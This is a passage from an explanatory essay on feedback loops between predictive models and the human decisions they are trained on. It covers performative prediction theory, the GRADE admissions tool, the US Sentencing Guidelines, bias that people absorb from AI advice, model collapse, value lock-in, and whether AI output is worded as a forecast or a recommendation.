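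GRADE was especially exposed to this because it gave heavy weight to the past admission rate of applicants from the same university. Suppose the committee had admitted two of ten applicants from a small college, and GRADE's low scores then led it to reject five more after brief checks. The college's admission rate would fall from 20 percent to 13 percent, and its next applicant would start with a lower score.

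It isn't publicly known whether the department ever retrained GRADE on decisions made with it. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the university declined to say whether it had told applicants that it stored their data for retraining. If the department never retrained GRADE, the model kept applying the standards of 2009 to 2012 for seven years. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, seems to have assumed this when he told GRADE's creators that they had built in the committee's bias as of 2013 and used it ever since.

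On 30 November 2020, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised GRADE on Twitter. The next day, while Rolston was speaking at an online talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had stopped using the program, citing the potential to encode bias. A university spokesperson later said instead that changes in data and software had made GRADE too hard to maintain. The department had stopped using it in early 2020, so the public criticism can't have been the cause, though private doubts may have been.

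GRADE's creators defended it by pointing out that it gave no weight to sex or ethnicity when they included those features. Inside Higher Ed reports that critics replied that other features can carry the same information, such as attendance at a women's college or the wording of recommendation letters. The critics' argument is stronger, because a weight of zero shows only that sex and ethnicity added nothing to the prediction once the program had the other features. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody appeared to have compared the scores of different groups, which would have been a more direct test.

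### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave loops of this kind a general theory. They write θ for the adjustable numbers in a model and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model. In an ordinary prediction problem the data are the same whatever θ is. Here they depend on it, so "the best model" can mean two things:

- A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θₛ), the data that θₛ itself produces.
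- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if its average loss on its own data, D(θₒ), is as low as any model can achieve on the data that model would produce.

Developers retrain to find a model that best fits the data it produces. They take the data that the current model produced, find the model that fits them best, and repeat. When the best fit is the model they already have, further retraining changes nothing.

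The stable model and the optimal model can differ even in a simple case, adapted here from an example by Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose officers working alone would approve 70 percent of a group of strong files, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent raises their approval rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because it produces a rate of 70 + 0.2 × 25, which is 75. A forecast of 83.3 percent produces a rate of 76.7, so it is nearly seven points too high. Yet, as in the earlier example of a forecast that steers decisions, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), so the optimal model overstates the approval rate.

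Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how much the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss function curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the loss function's slope, which training follows. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the sentencing example with squared error, ε is w and both β and γ are 2, so the condition becomes w < 1 and each retraining multiplies the distance by w, as in the table.

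If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. If officers do the opposite of every forecast, a model retrained on the latest round will forecast 100 percent, then 0, then 100 again, without end. With milder defiance, such as a w of −0.5, the sentences in the burglary example still converge on 30, running 35, 27.5, 31.25 and so on.

### Settling in a bad place

When retraining stops changing a bank's model, the model may still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is also the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data always equal 0.7θ, and the loss for a model θ on data z is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better. A model at 1 produces data of 0.7, and the best fit to those data is a model at 0.7. That model produces data of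 0.49, so the next model is 0.49, and the sequence approaches 0. Each retraining picks the best model for the current data, but the loss on the data each new model produces rises from −0.2 to about −0.1 and then toward 0, the highest value possible.

This is an artificial problem, and Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. Miller and colleagues reply that the guaranteed bound on that distance is often too large to be useful. Their example also shows a broader limitation of retraining, which never tries out the data that a different model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

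In the burglary example, any w below 1 eventually leads to a forecast of 30 months, the sentence the judges themselves think is right. That forecast is stable and has no prediction error, even if 30 months is the wrong sentence.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a firm that trains a model on its experts' decisions, shows the experts the predictions, and trains again on what they decide. The firm never observes the right answer. Suppose the first model gives the correct diagnosis for 70 percent of patients. If doctors who see its output get 76 percent right, the next model learns to get 76 percent right, and quality rises until the doctors no longer improve on the model's predictions. If the first model confuses them and they get only 66 percent right, the next model starts from 66 percent and quality falls. The doctors and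 the model end up in agreement in both cases, so a firm that tracks only agreement can't tell whether quality is rising or falling. The process may also have several stable points of different quality, and the quality of the first model can then determine which one the firm reaches.

To see which pattern people follow, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 participants solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing items with the highest total value within a weight limit. The researchers could calculate the best answer, but participants saw only a model's suggestion, whose quality varied between groups. People improved on the suggestion at many levels of quality. Sometimes they submitted a worse answer than the suggestion, although they could have compared the two by adding up the values. Paying them for good answers made no difference. From these responses, the researchers calculated that repeated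 retraining would settle at about 92 percent of the maximum value.

The figure is encouraging, but they inferred it from single rounds and did not run the loop. Anyone can also add up the value of a knapsack, while a doctor or loan officer has no such total to help them improve on a model. Dratsch's radiologists and Green and Chen's participants were poor at telling good advice from bad.

### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

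The older theorems guaranteed convergence only where the model's influence is limited. Two results from 2026 go further. Hardt separates the data into the model's own influence and a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, and proves that retraining recovers the signal even if it is comparatively weak. If clicks on a website are 90 percent due to the site's ranking and 10 percent due to the quality of the item, retraining eventually settles on quality. Where the influence is strong enough to make predictions grow without limit, developers have to limit them, for example by penalising large values. The predictions then preserve the order of the items but not their absolute size, which is enough for ranking videos but not for telling a court how many months a sentence will be.

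In the sentencing loop, the stable signal is the judges' own view, and Hardt's method can recover it early. The first three forecasts were 20, 22 and 23.6 months, so they rose by 2 and then 1.6, and the ratio of those steps, 0.8, is w. The judges' view is then (22 − 0.8 × 20) / 0.2, or 30 months. If the court kept its old files, it could learn this after two retrainings, whereas the loop's forecasts would take decades to come close to 30 months at one retraining a year.

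The calculation is correct only if the judges' own view stayed at 30 months throughout. A second court could produce identical records if its judges ignored the forecast completely but gradually changed their minds, favouring 22 months in the first year and 23.6 in the second. The same arithmetic would then give a w of 0.8 and a true view of 30 months, both wrong. Hardt notes that when the signal or the influence changes over time, the ratio of steps no longer measures the influence. To tell the two courts apart, someone has to find out what the judges decide without the forecast.

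A stable signal can also reflect poor judgement. The loan officers' 10-point deduction for irregular income doesn't depend on the model, so retraining will preserve it along with the sound parts of their judgement.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumptions about how people respond. They consider "no-regret" methods, which over many rounds do about as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that any such method leads to a stable mixture, in which the institution picks at random among the models trained so far. This holds even when a single stable model does not exist or is impractical to compute.

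When officers do the opposite of every forecast, a model retrained only on the latest round produces forecasts that swing between 0 and 100 percent forever. A model retrained on all rounds sees roughly equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so its forecasts settle near 50 percent. Keeping old data badly slowed the court's adjustment, but here it prevents the swings. Picking models at random would be awkward for a lender because two identical applicants could get different forecasts on the same morning.

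### People who know they are training a model

Besides being swayed by a forecast, people may decide differently because they know that a model will learn from their decisions. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Of 213 participants, 110 learned that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and they saw a picture of a webcam in each round as a reminder. The other 103 played the same game without this information.

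Those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which ranged from $1 to $3, but the two groups responded alike to fair offers. In a second experiment, people behaved the same way when their answers would train an AI that only others would face, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

The change also persisted after people stopped training the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, although the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything. According to Government Technology, the first session took around five minutes and the second came two or three days later. Kool told WashU that the motive remains unclear and that participants may have followed their natural dislike of unfair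 offers. Later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) also suggest that people relied more on intuition than on calculation.

The stakes were tiny. In the first experiment, participants received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents at the time. If a judge added months to a sentence to teach a model, a real defendant would have to serve them, and few judges would knowingly do that.

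The loop could magnify even a small habit of this kind. Suppose judges whose own view is 30 months give the forecast a weight w of 0.8, then add one month because they think the forecasts run too low. The next forecast includes the extra month, and they add another. The forecast stops rising only at 35 months, where 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 35 + 1 = 35. In general, adding s months each time raises the final forecast by s / (1 − w), so the people who defer most would distort the model most. Nobody has tested this in an institution, but it suggests that telling staff about retraining, which seems only fair, could change the data.

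### Training on the model's own output

If w reaches 1, the people making the decisions add nothing and the model trains on its own output. In the burglary example, the forecast stays at 20 months, every judge imposes 20 months, and the spread of sentences drops to zero in the first round.

When models that generate varied text or images are trained on their predecessors' output, rare outcomes disappear first, because each model learns from a finite sample. The errors accumulate with each generation. Suppose a model imitates a court and gives a suspended sentence in 1 percent of cases. In 100 sentences drawn from it, there is about a 37 percent chance that no suspended sentence appears. If none appears, a successor trained on those 100 will never produce one, and neither will a model trained on the successor's output. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang,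 Niu and Li, 2026) summarises the research on this process, known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is inevitable in certain simple models trained only on their predecessors' output, and found severe degradation in experiments.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a model retrained on its own output still converges on the true distribution if fresh human data arrive in every round. This holds even if developers keep all the synthetic data. The guaranteed speed depends on the share of human data. With a share of 20 percent, the error falls at least as fast as 1/t^0.2, where t is the number of rounds, provided the model would learn at least that fast from clean data. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. If the human data come from a source with a fixed bias, the model converges on the biased distribution instead.

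The average sentence is the same whether judges decide 20 of every 100 cases without a forecast and copy it in the other 80, or move 80 percent of the way to the forecast in all 100 (a w of 0.8). The difference is in how the data reflect disagreement among judges. In the first case, the 20 sentences decided without a forecast would still range from 24 to 36 months, and a developer who knew which they were could train on them alone. In the second, no sentence in the file is one that any of the judges would have chosen on their own, and no filter can separate the judge's share from the model's.

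## Changing standards and value lock-in

In the burglary example, the model learned a standard of 20 months and the judges later came to favour 30. Old decisions can also mislead a model for reasons other than a change of mind. The example also assumed that the judges would keep favouring 30 months no matter how many lower forecasts they read.

### Why past decisions go out of date

A lender's files can go out of date because the applicants change. If few old files describe people who drive for a delivery company, a model trained on those files has little evidence about how the officers would judge such a driver, though it may still predict their decisions on salaried applicants correctly. The officers haven't changed how they judge, so the lender mainly needs their decisions on the new kind of file.

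The bank's knowledge can also change while its applicants and aims stay the same. Suppose the bank discovers that borrowers with irregular income repay as often as anyone else. Then the officers' 10-point deduction was a mistake by the bank's own standard. Repayment records could have revealed the mistake, at least among the borrowers the bank approved.

Values change when people want something different from the same kind of decision. The bank's directors might accept a lower profit to lend in a town they used to avoid, or judges might decide that burglary deserves 30 months. Repayment records can't show whether the new lending policy is right, and reoffending statistics can't show how much punishment a burglar deserves. The only evidence of the new standard is what people say and decide. Deferring to the AI's forecast therefore does more damage after a change in values than after a discovery,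 because outcomes can confirm a discovery.

A developer can often spot new kinds of applicant because the facts in their files look different. But when officers start giving different answers to the same files, the developer can't tell from the numbers alone whether the officers learned something or their values changed.

### How quickly hospital orders age

Doctors' orders for tests and drugs are decision labels. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues used orders from Stanford University Hospital to build a program that suggests orders much as an online shop suggests products that customers have bought together. They gave it data from the first four hours of each admission in 2013 and compared its top ten suggestions with what clinicians ordered over the next day. When the program was trained on orders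 from 2009, 30 percent of its suggestions matched the clinicians' orders, compared with 37 percent when it was trained on orders from 2012. Training on all four years together did no better than training on 2012 alone.

In a slightly different test with the same years, a single month of orders from 2012 predicted those of 2013 better than twelve months from 2009 did. Suggestions based on the 2012 month were right 27 percent of the time and covered 52 percent of the actual orders, compared with 22 percent and 43 percent for those based on the 2009 data. Adding older years helped only if each record counted for less as it aged, with its weight halving about every four months. At that rate, a year-old order counts for an eighth as much as a new one, and a three-year-old order for about one five-hundredth.

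The average combines very different results for different illnesses. For each diagnosis, Chen and colleagues compared the typical orders of 2009 and 2012, using a score that runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Chemotherapy scored 0.67, because the standard drugs had hardly changed. Pneumonia scored only 0.35. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, doctors ordered many flu tests and antiviral drugs, but in 2012 they mostly ordered antibiotics. They may have held the same views about flu in both years and had fewer patients with it in 2012.

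Joint pain scored 0.29. Typical orders changed from investigating arthritis to relieving pain with opioids, and Chen and colleagues saw signs that medical teams had taken over these patients from surgical teams. About a third of the clinicians who placed orders also stopped appearing in the data each year. A hospital's average practice can therefore change because different doctors are treating its patients, even if no doctor changes their mind.

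None of these examples is clearly a change in values, and the four months can't be used to estimate how quickly a sentencing standard goes out of date. The tests also used stored records, so the suggestions could not have influenced the orders they predicted. If clinicians in a hospital followed such suggestions, old data would appear to go out of date more slowly, because the program would keep the old orders in use.

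### When the judges' own view moves

The equation for the retraining loop, d = (1 − w)j + wf, kept the judges' own view, j, fixed at 30 months. Suppose instead that reading forecasts gradually changes what they think is right, so that each round their view moves towards the forecast, f, by a share h of the gap:

next j = j − h(j − f)

With w at 0.8 and h at 0.05, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Forecast | Judges' own view | Recorded sentence |
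|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 29.13 | 24.63 |
| 4 | 24.63 | 28.84 | 25.47 |
| Eventually | 28 | 28 | 28 |

In each round the forecast rises by 20 percent of the gap and the judges' view falls by 5 percent of it, so the judges give up one month for every four that the forecast gains. They meet at 28 months. In general, the share of the intended change that the court loses is

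h / (1 − w + h)

If w is 0.95, the forecast and the judges each move by 5 percent of the gap and meet halfway, at 25 months. Half of the change is lost, although h is the same as before. If w is 1, the forecast never moves and the judges return to 20 months.

The gap between the judges and the forecast closes faster when the judges' own view moves toward the forecast. When w is 0.8, the gap halves in about 2.4 rounds, compared with 3 when their view was fixed. When w is 0.95, it halves in 6.6 rounds instead of 13.5. An administrator who tracked disagreement would mistake this faster convergence for an improvement.

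Retraining less often makes the loss worse. If the court kept using the original model, the forecast would stay at 20 months. After ten rounds of reading it, the judges would favour about 26 months, and eventually they would favour 20 again.

The loss is permanent only if nothing renews the judges' reasons for wanting 30 months. If victims' testimony, or the arrival of new judges who have not read the forecasts, moves the judges' view back towards 30 by even a small share of the distance each round, the forecast eventually reaches 30 as long as w is below 1, though this can take a very long time. If that share is 2 percent, with w at 0.8 and h at 0.05, the remaining shortfall eventually takes about 44 rounds to halve.

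### How people absorb a system's errors

The size of h matters a great deal here, and several experiments give some idea of it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first group answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time. As with the yes-or-no loan forecasts, the model had enlarged a small bias in inconsistent decisions.

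A new group of 50 people then worked with the network. Beforehand, they answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For each new set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs, which they did in about a third of disagreements. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also drifted toward "more sad". The average rose to 56.3 percent, and in the last of six blocks it was 61.4 percent. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead of the network's, showed no such drift.

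By the last block, people had moved about three quarters of the way from their own rate to the network's. That is a very large h for one session, but a guess about faces glimpsed for half a second is easier to shift than a judge's view of burglary. The effect was much smaller in another experiment, where participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. Their estimates rose by about two points, or 8 percent of the algorithm's error, and they underestimated how much the algorithm had influenced them.

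Participants also learned from the dots algorithm when it was always right, and their own estimates became more accurate. A high h therefore helps if the system's answer is better than the person's, as it might be after a medical discovery, but does harm if the person has changed their standard for a good reason and the system still uses the old one.

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) also tested people after taking the AI away. Their participants classified invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, which had a 40/60 mix of colours. This type was easy to classify, and participants who started without the AI got only 7 percent of these samples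 wrong.

Participants who started with the AI got 37 percent of them wrong, and still got 33 percent wrong after it was switched off. They also tended to apply the AI's mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never advised them. Practising alone first did not protect the other group, whose errors rose from 7 to 37 percent once they received the advice. About 81 percent of all participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

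Participants did the unassisted part right after the assisted part, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain after a month. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that people picked up less of the bias if they heard beforehand that the AI could be wrong. The people who were warned still made more errors than those who had worked without the AI.

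According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the hospital, oversaw an AI model that read children's kidney ultrasounds. The model was in a silent trial, in which its output was not supposed to inform care, but Rickard learned to anticipate its answers. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 percent.

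The hospital considers this a benefit because children avoided unnecessary scans. This is one person's experience, and that person was also gaining three years of practice, so the model may not be the only cause. But it suggests that h can be above zero even where w should be zero by design.

### The US Sentencing Guidelines

American federal courts have used a published summary of past sentences since 1987. Before then, judges could choose from very broad ranges of punishment and did not have to explain their choice. Congress set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. In its review of the guidelines' first fifteen years, the Commission describes analysing detailed reports on 10,000 offenders and further data on more than 100,000 past sentences. It used the average prison term for each type of crime to set a starting level, then added or subtracted for the facts that had raised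 or lowered sentences in the data.

This is close to what Goldberg did with his clinicians, except that the Commission changed some of the results. It thought judges had been too lenient with white-collar offenders, and Congress had ordered long minimum terms for drug offences. Congress also abolished parole. The typical federal offender sentenced in 2002 could expect to serve almost 50 months, compared with just under 25 in 1984. So the Guidelines preserved some old standards and replaced others, and judges had to follow both.

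In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the federal Sentencing Guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the recommended range, but they could then choose a sentence outside it. If judges had stayed close to the ranges only because the law required it, their sentences should have moved away from them after the ruling.

Sentences did move away from the Guidelines, but not far. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Influence of the Guidelines on Federal Sentencing* (2020), the average sentence was 10.2 percent below the average guideline minimum in 2004 and 17.9 percent below it in 2011, after which the difference stabilised. The size of this rise depends on the starting year, because the difference was already 17.2 percent in 2000 and 2001, when the Guidelines were still binding. These figures also include reductions for offenders who helped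 prosecutors, which averaged 51.8 percent and which a judge can grant only if the government asks.

Judge Mark Bennett blamed anchoring. *Judicial Discretion Lit Review* quotes his 2014 article, which describes a "gravitational pull" so strong that making the ranges advisory had little or no effect on average sentences. But sentences might also have stayed near the ranges because judges thought the ranges were about right. By then, many judges had sentenced under the Guidelines for their whole time on the federal bench, so even sincere agreement could be partly a product of the system, as h would predict.

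Comparing particular offences helps somewhat to separate these explanations. Congress had raised the ranges for possessing child pornography, and after 2005 judges increasingly sentenced below them, so judges don't follow every number they are given. The ranges for firearms offences had also risen steeply, mostly on the Commission's own initiative, and prison terms had roughly doubled. Yet sentences for these offences stayed close to the ranges. Judges seem to have absorbed or accepted the firearms increase and resisted the child pornography increase, and no single value of w or h would describe both responses.

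In 2014 the U.S. Sentencing Commission lowered the offense levels for drug trafficking, and the gap between the guideline range and the average sentence shrank. The Commission takes this as a sign that the drug guideline had gained influence. But many judges were already sentencing below the old range, so the new range may have come closer to what they wanted. If a lender retrained its model on recent decisions, its forecasts would agree more often with its loan officers' decisions for the same reason, even if the officers ignored the forecasts.

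### Language models and the Lock-in Hypothesis

A language model used by millions of people could have a similar effect on what they believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. These ideas can be false beliefs as well as values. In their account, the model learns what people think, repeats it to them, and then learns again from people whose confidence it has strengthened.

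Their mathematical version has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same number. Each person keeps taking measurements that are right on average, so anyone working alone would eventually find the answer. People also tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. They mistakenly treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI. As a result, they count their own opinions twice, tell the AI about their increased confidence, and count the same opinions again in the next round.

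Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and finds the truth otherwise. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If both are 0.2, the left side is 4, and the group's confidence soon roughly quadruples each time its beliefs pass through the AI and back. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't keep up, so the errors in the earliest ones become permanent. In the burglary example, a small but steady supply of reasons was enough to bring the court back to 30 months, because the judges did not become more certain with every round.

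How easy the threshold is to cross depends on how the weights change with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions. If the AI averaged its users' views, giving each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's view more than their own.

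For a simulation in the same paper, Qiu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1-Nano play both 100 members of the public and an authority they consulted. The opinions came from Reddit posts on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the authority read everyone's view and announced a summary, and the members revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, opinions that started out varied ended up bunched near one extreme.

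This shows that such a loop can produce agreement without new facts, but the set-up favours that result because the instructions fixed how much the members trusted the authority and nobody received new evidence. Since one language model played every part, the drift to an extreme may also reflect that model's tendencies more than how people would behave.

For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

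They also looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in variety turned downward at each date, although other measures of variety gave unclear results for one of them. Among the most active 1 percent of users, the updates were associated with less variety in all six versions of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it is better at certain tasks, people may bring it a narrower range of requests without changing their beliefs. The data also can't establish lock-in, because they don't show whether anyone's beliefs were false or became harder to change.

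### What consistency is worth

Slow change has advantages too, since freeing judges from a common standard can make sentences less consistent. Before the Guidelines, research had found that some federal judges were consistently harsher than their colleagues, so a defendant's sentence depended partly on which judge took the case. The Guidelines made sentences easier to predict, and judges had to give reasons in open court that a higher court could review. After 2005, differences between judges continued to grow, even within the same courthouse. Differences between groups of defendants also grew, including how much longer black men's sentences were, on average, than those of similar white men.

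Deference can also protect people from a passing mood. Suppose a notorious burglary leads judges to favour 30 months for one year, then return to 20. With w at 0.8, burglars sentenced that year get 22 months instead of 30. The same deference would slow a lasting reform, and in the first year nobody can be sure whether the change is a reform or a panic.

People also hold on to old standards without a model. *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker* (2014) notes that an organisation's norms tend to change more slowly than the law. The Stanford hospital already had order sets, lists of recommended orders that experts write by hand. These lists predicted doctors' 2013 orders less accurately than a model trained on orders from 2009. Order sets are meant to recommend good practice, not predict behaviour, so some of the difference may be deliberate. Still, a hospital that rejected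 the model as out of date and relied on its order sets would be using a guide that matched current practice even less.

So a standard that has lasted for decades is not necessarily locked in. Value lock-in means that a system keeps reproducing a standard after people would otherwise have changed it. Asking the people concerned whether they still agree with the standard is an unreliable test because of h. At the end of the loop in the table, judges who once favoured 30 months sincerely favour 28, and the model's figure is also 28. The disagreement can then be found only if someone wrote down the earlier view.

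New evidence can show whether a court's stated reasons determine its sentences. Suppose two courts both give 28 months for burglary. Judges in the first considered 30 but rejected it because a study suggested that longer terms did not reduce burglary. If a better study finds that they do, these judges should raise their sentences. Judges in the second drifted to 28 by reading forecasts. They may cite the same study to justify their sentences, but if they still give 28 months after it has been refuted, the study was not what kept them at that number.

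Precedent does fairly well by this test. A court that follows an earlier ruling can read the reasons for it, a dissenting judge can publish an objection, and a higher court can overrule it. The Guidelines do less well. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* criticizes the Commission for never rewriting its manual to reflect that judges no longer had to follow it. But the ranges are public, so a critic can argue that a particular one is too high, and the Commission can lower it, as it did for drug offences.

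A model trained on a court's own sentences has no such entry for burglary. A critic would have to persuade the judges one at a time, and they would read the old forecast before each decision. If the judges also had to justify any departure from the forecast to their superiors first, as in the Chinese courts that use deviation alerts, few of the persuaded judges might record a different sentence for the next model to learn from.

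## Saying whether an output is a forecast or a recommendation

A judge who reads "28 months" on a screen can't tell from the number whether the court usually gives that sentence or whether someone has concluded that the offence deserves it. The easiest remedy is for the screen to say which it is. Experiments suggest that wording changes what people do, although the best of them compared a recommendation with a warning about risk, not with a forecast of the person's own decision.

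### What experiments on wording found

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. They randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same summary described a white man to one participant and a black man to another.

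Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from a language model. The researchers had biased one version of the model to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was worded as an instruction for some people ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and as a flag for others ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

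People who decided alone showed no measurable bias. When a biased model gave clinicians instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If clinicians called the police on 30 of every 100 white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40 of every 100 African-American men. When the same model gave flags instead, none of the four ratios was reliably different from 1.

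The next table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model suggested it.

| Participants | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags reduced deference to the good model as well as the bad one. Non-experts did not measurably follow the unbiased flags. Clinicians followed them to some extent and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model called for the police unreasonably often. A hospital that uses flags instead of instructions is therefore better protected against a bad model but benefits less from a good one. The effect on racial bias is less certain than the effect on deference. The clinicians' ratio for African-American men fell from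 1.54 with the instruction to 1.12 with the flag. With only 80 to 90 clinicians in each group, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

These flags described a risk, which is a fact about the caller, so the participant still had to apply the rule about violence and choose what to do. "You would probably call the police" names an action, as the instruction does, and gives no information about the caller. It is a description only in its grammar, so people might respond to it as they did to the instruction.

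*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians do better with information alone or with a recommendation added. Thirty-five doctors and other providers worked through 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, deciding under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support, in others a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and in a third set the screen also showed a risk estimate and recommendations after the spoken report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

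The analysis covered 816 decisions by 34 of the participants. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of support could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendations added anything.

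The timing is another reason to think that part of the apparent benefit probably came from chance or from differences between the cases. In the cases with recommendations, 64 percent of the final answers that people chose before any recommendation appeared were already correct, compared with 55 percent in the cases with information alone. Up to that point, both displays offered the same kind of summary. After a recommendation appeared, people changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 16 of 408 decisions.

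The participants' comments are more useful for deciding what to put on a screen. One surgeon who distrusted the system asked, "Whose recommendations is it using?" A surgical resident expected to be afraid of going against the AI, assuming that its developers had trained it on the best standard. A model trained on colleagues' past decisions has no such standard behind it, and someone would need to tell the resident that. Participants worried less about the summaries, which the same resident expected to be "pretty objective", although a summary can mislead by stressing the wrong finding. People might likewise trust a forecast too readily because it seems only to report what colleagues do.

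Softer wording may also make people more willing to use a system. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), intensive-care staff thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". This expectation about uptake is compatible with the emergency-call results, because people may consult a softly worded system more often and still follow its suggestions less often.

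### Delphi's verdicts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi on a public website, where it gave moral judgements on actions and questions that visitors typed in. The researchers had trained it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly made by paid online workers in the United States. These are decision labels, so Delphi was a model of the people who had supplied them, but its answers could be worded as recommendations. *Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021) reports that a visitor who asked about having an abortion received the answer "Delphi says: you should."

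A forecast would have used wording such as "most of the workers we paid would say you should", which a survey could have checked. The website's answers left out the workers. Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist, asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and the answer was yes. When he changed the number to 101, the answer was no. If the workers were almost evenly divided on such questions, a tiny change in the wording could change which answer was more likely. That change would be a small error in a forecast, but it is absurd as moral guidance.

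The researchers had described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that a moral judgement is a statement about how things ought to be, so a program that produces one for any situation can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms.

That claim seems right about Delphi's website but too broad for prediction in general. For example, "Seven in ten American adults would call this wrong" predicts moral judgements without making one. Delphi's output became a prescription because it didn't say whose judgement it was predicting, and wording that named those people could have fixed that.

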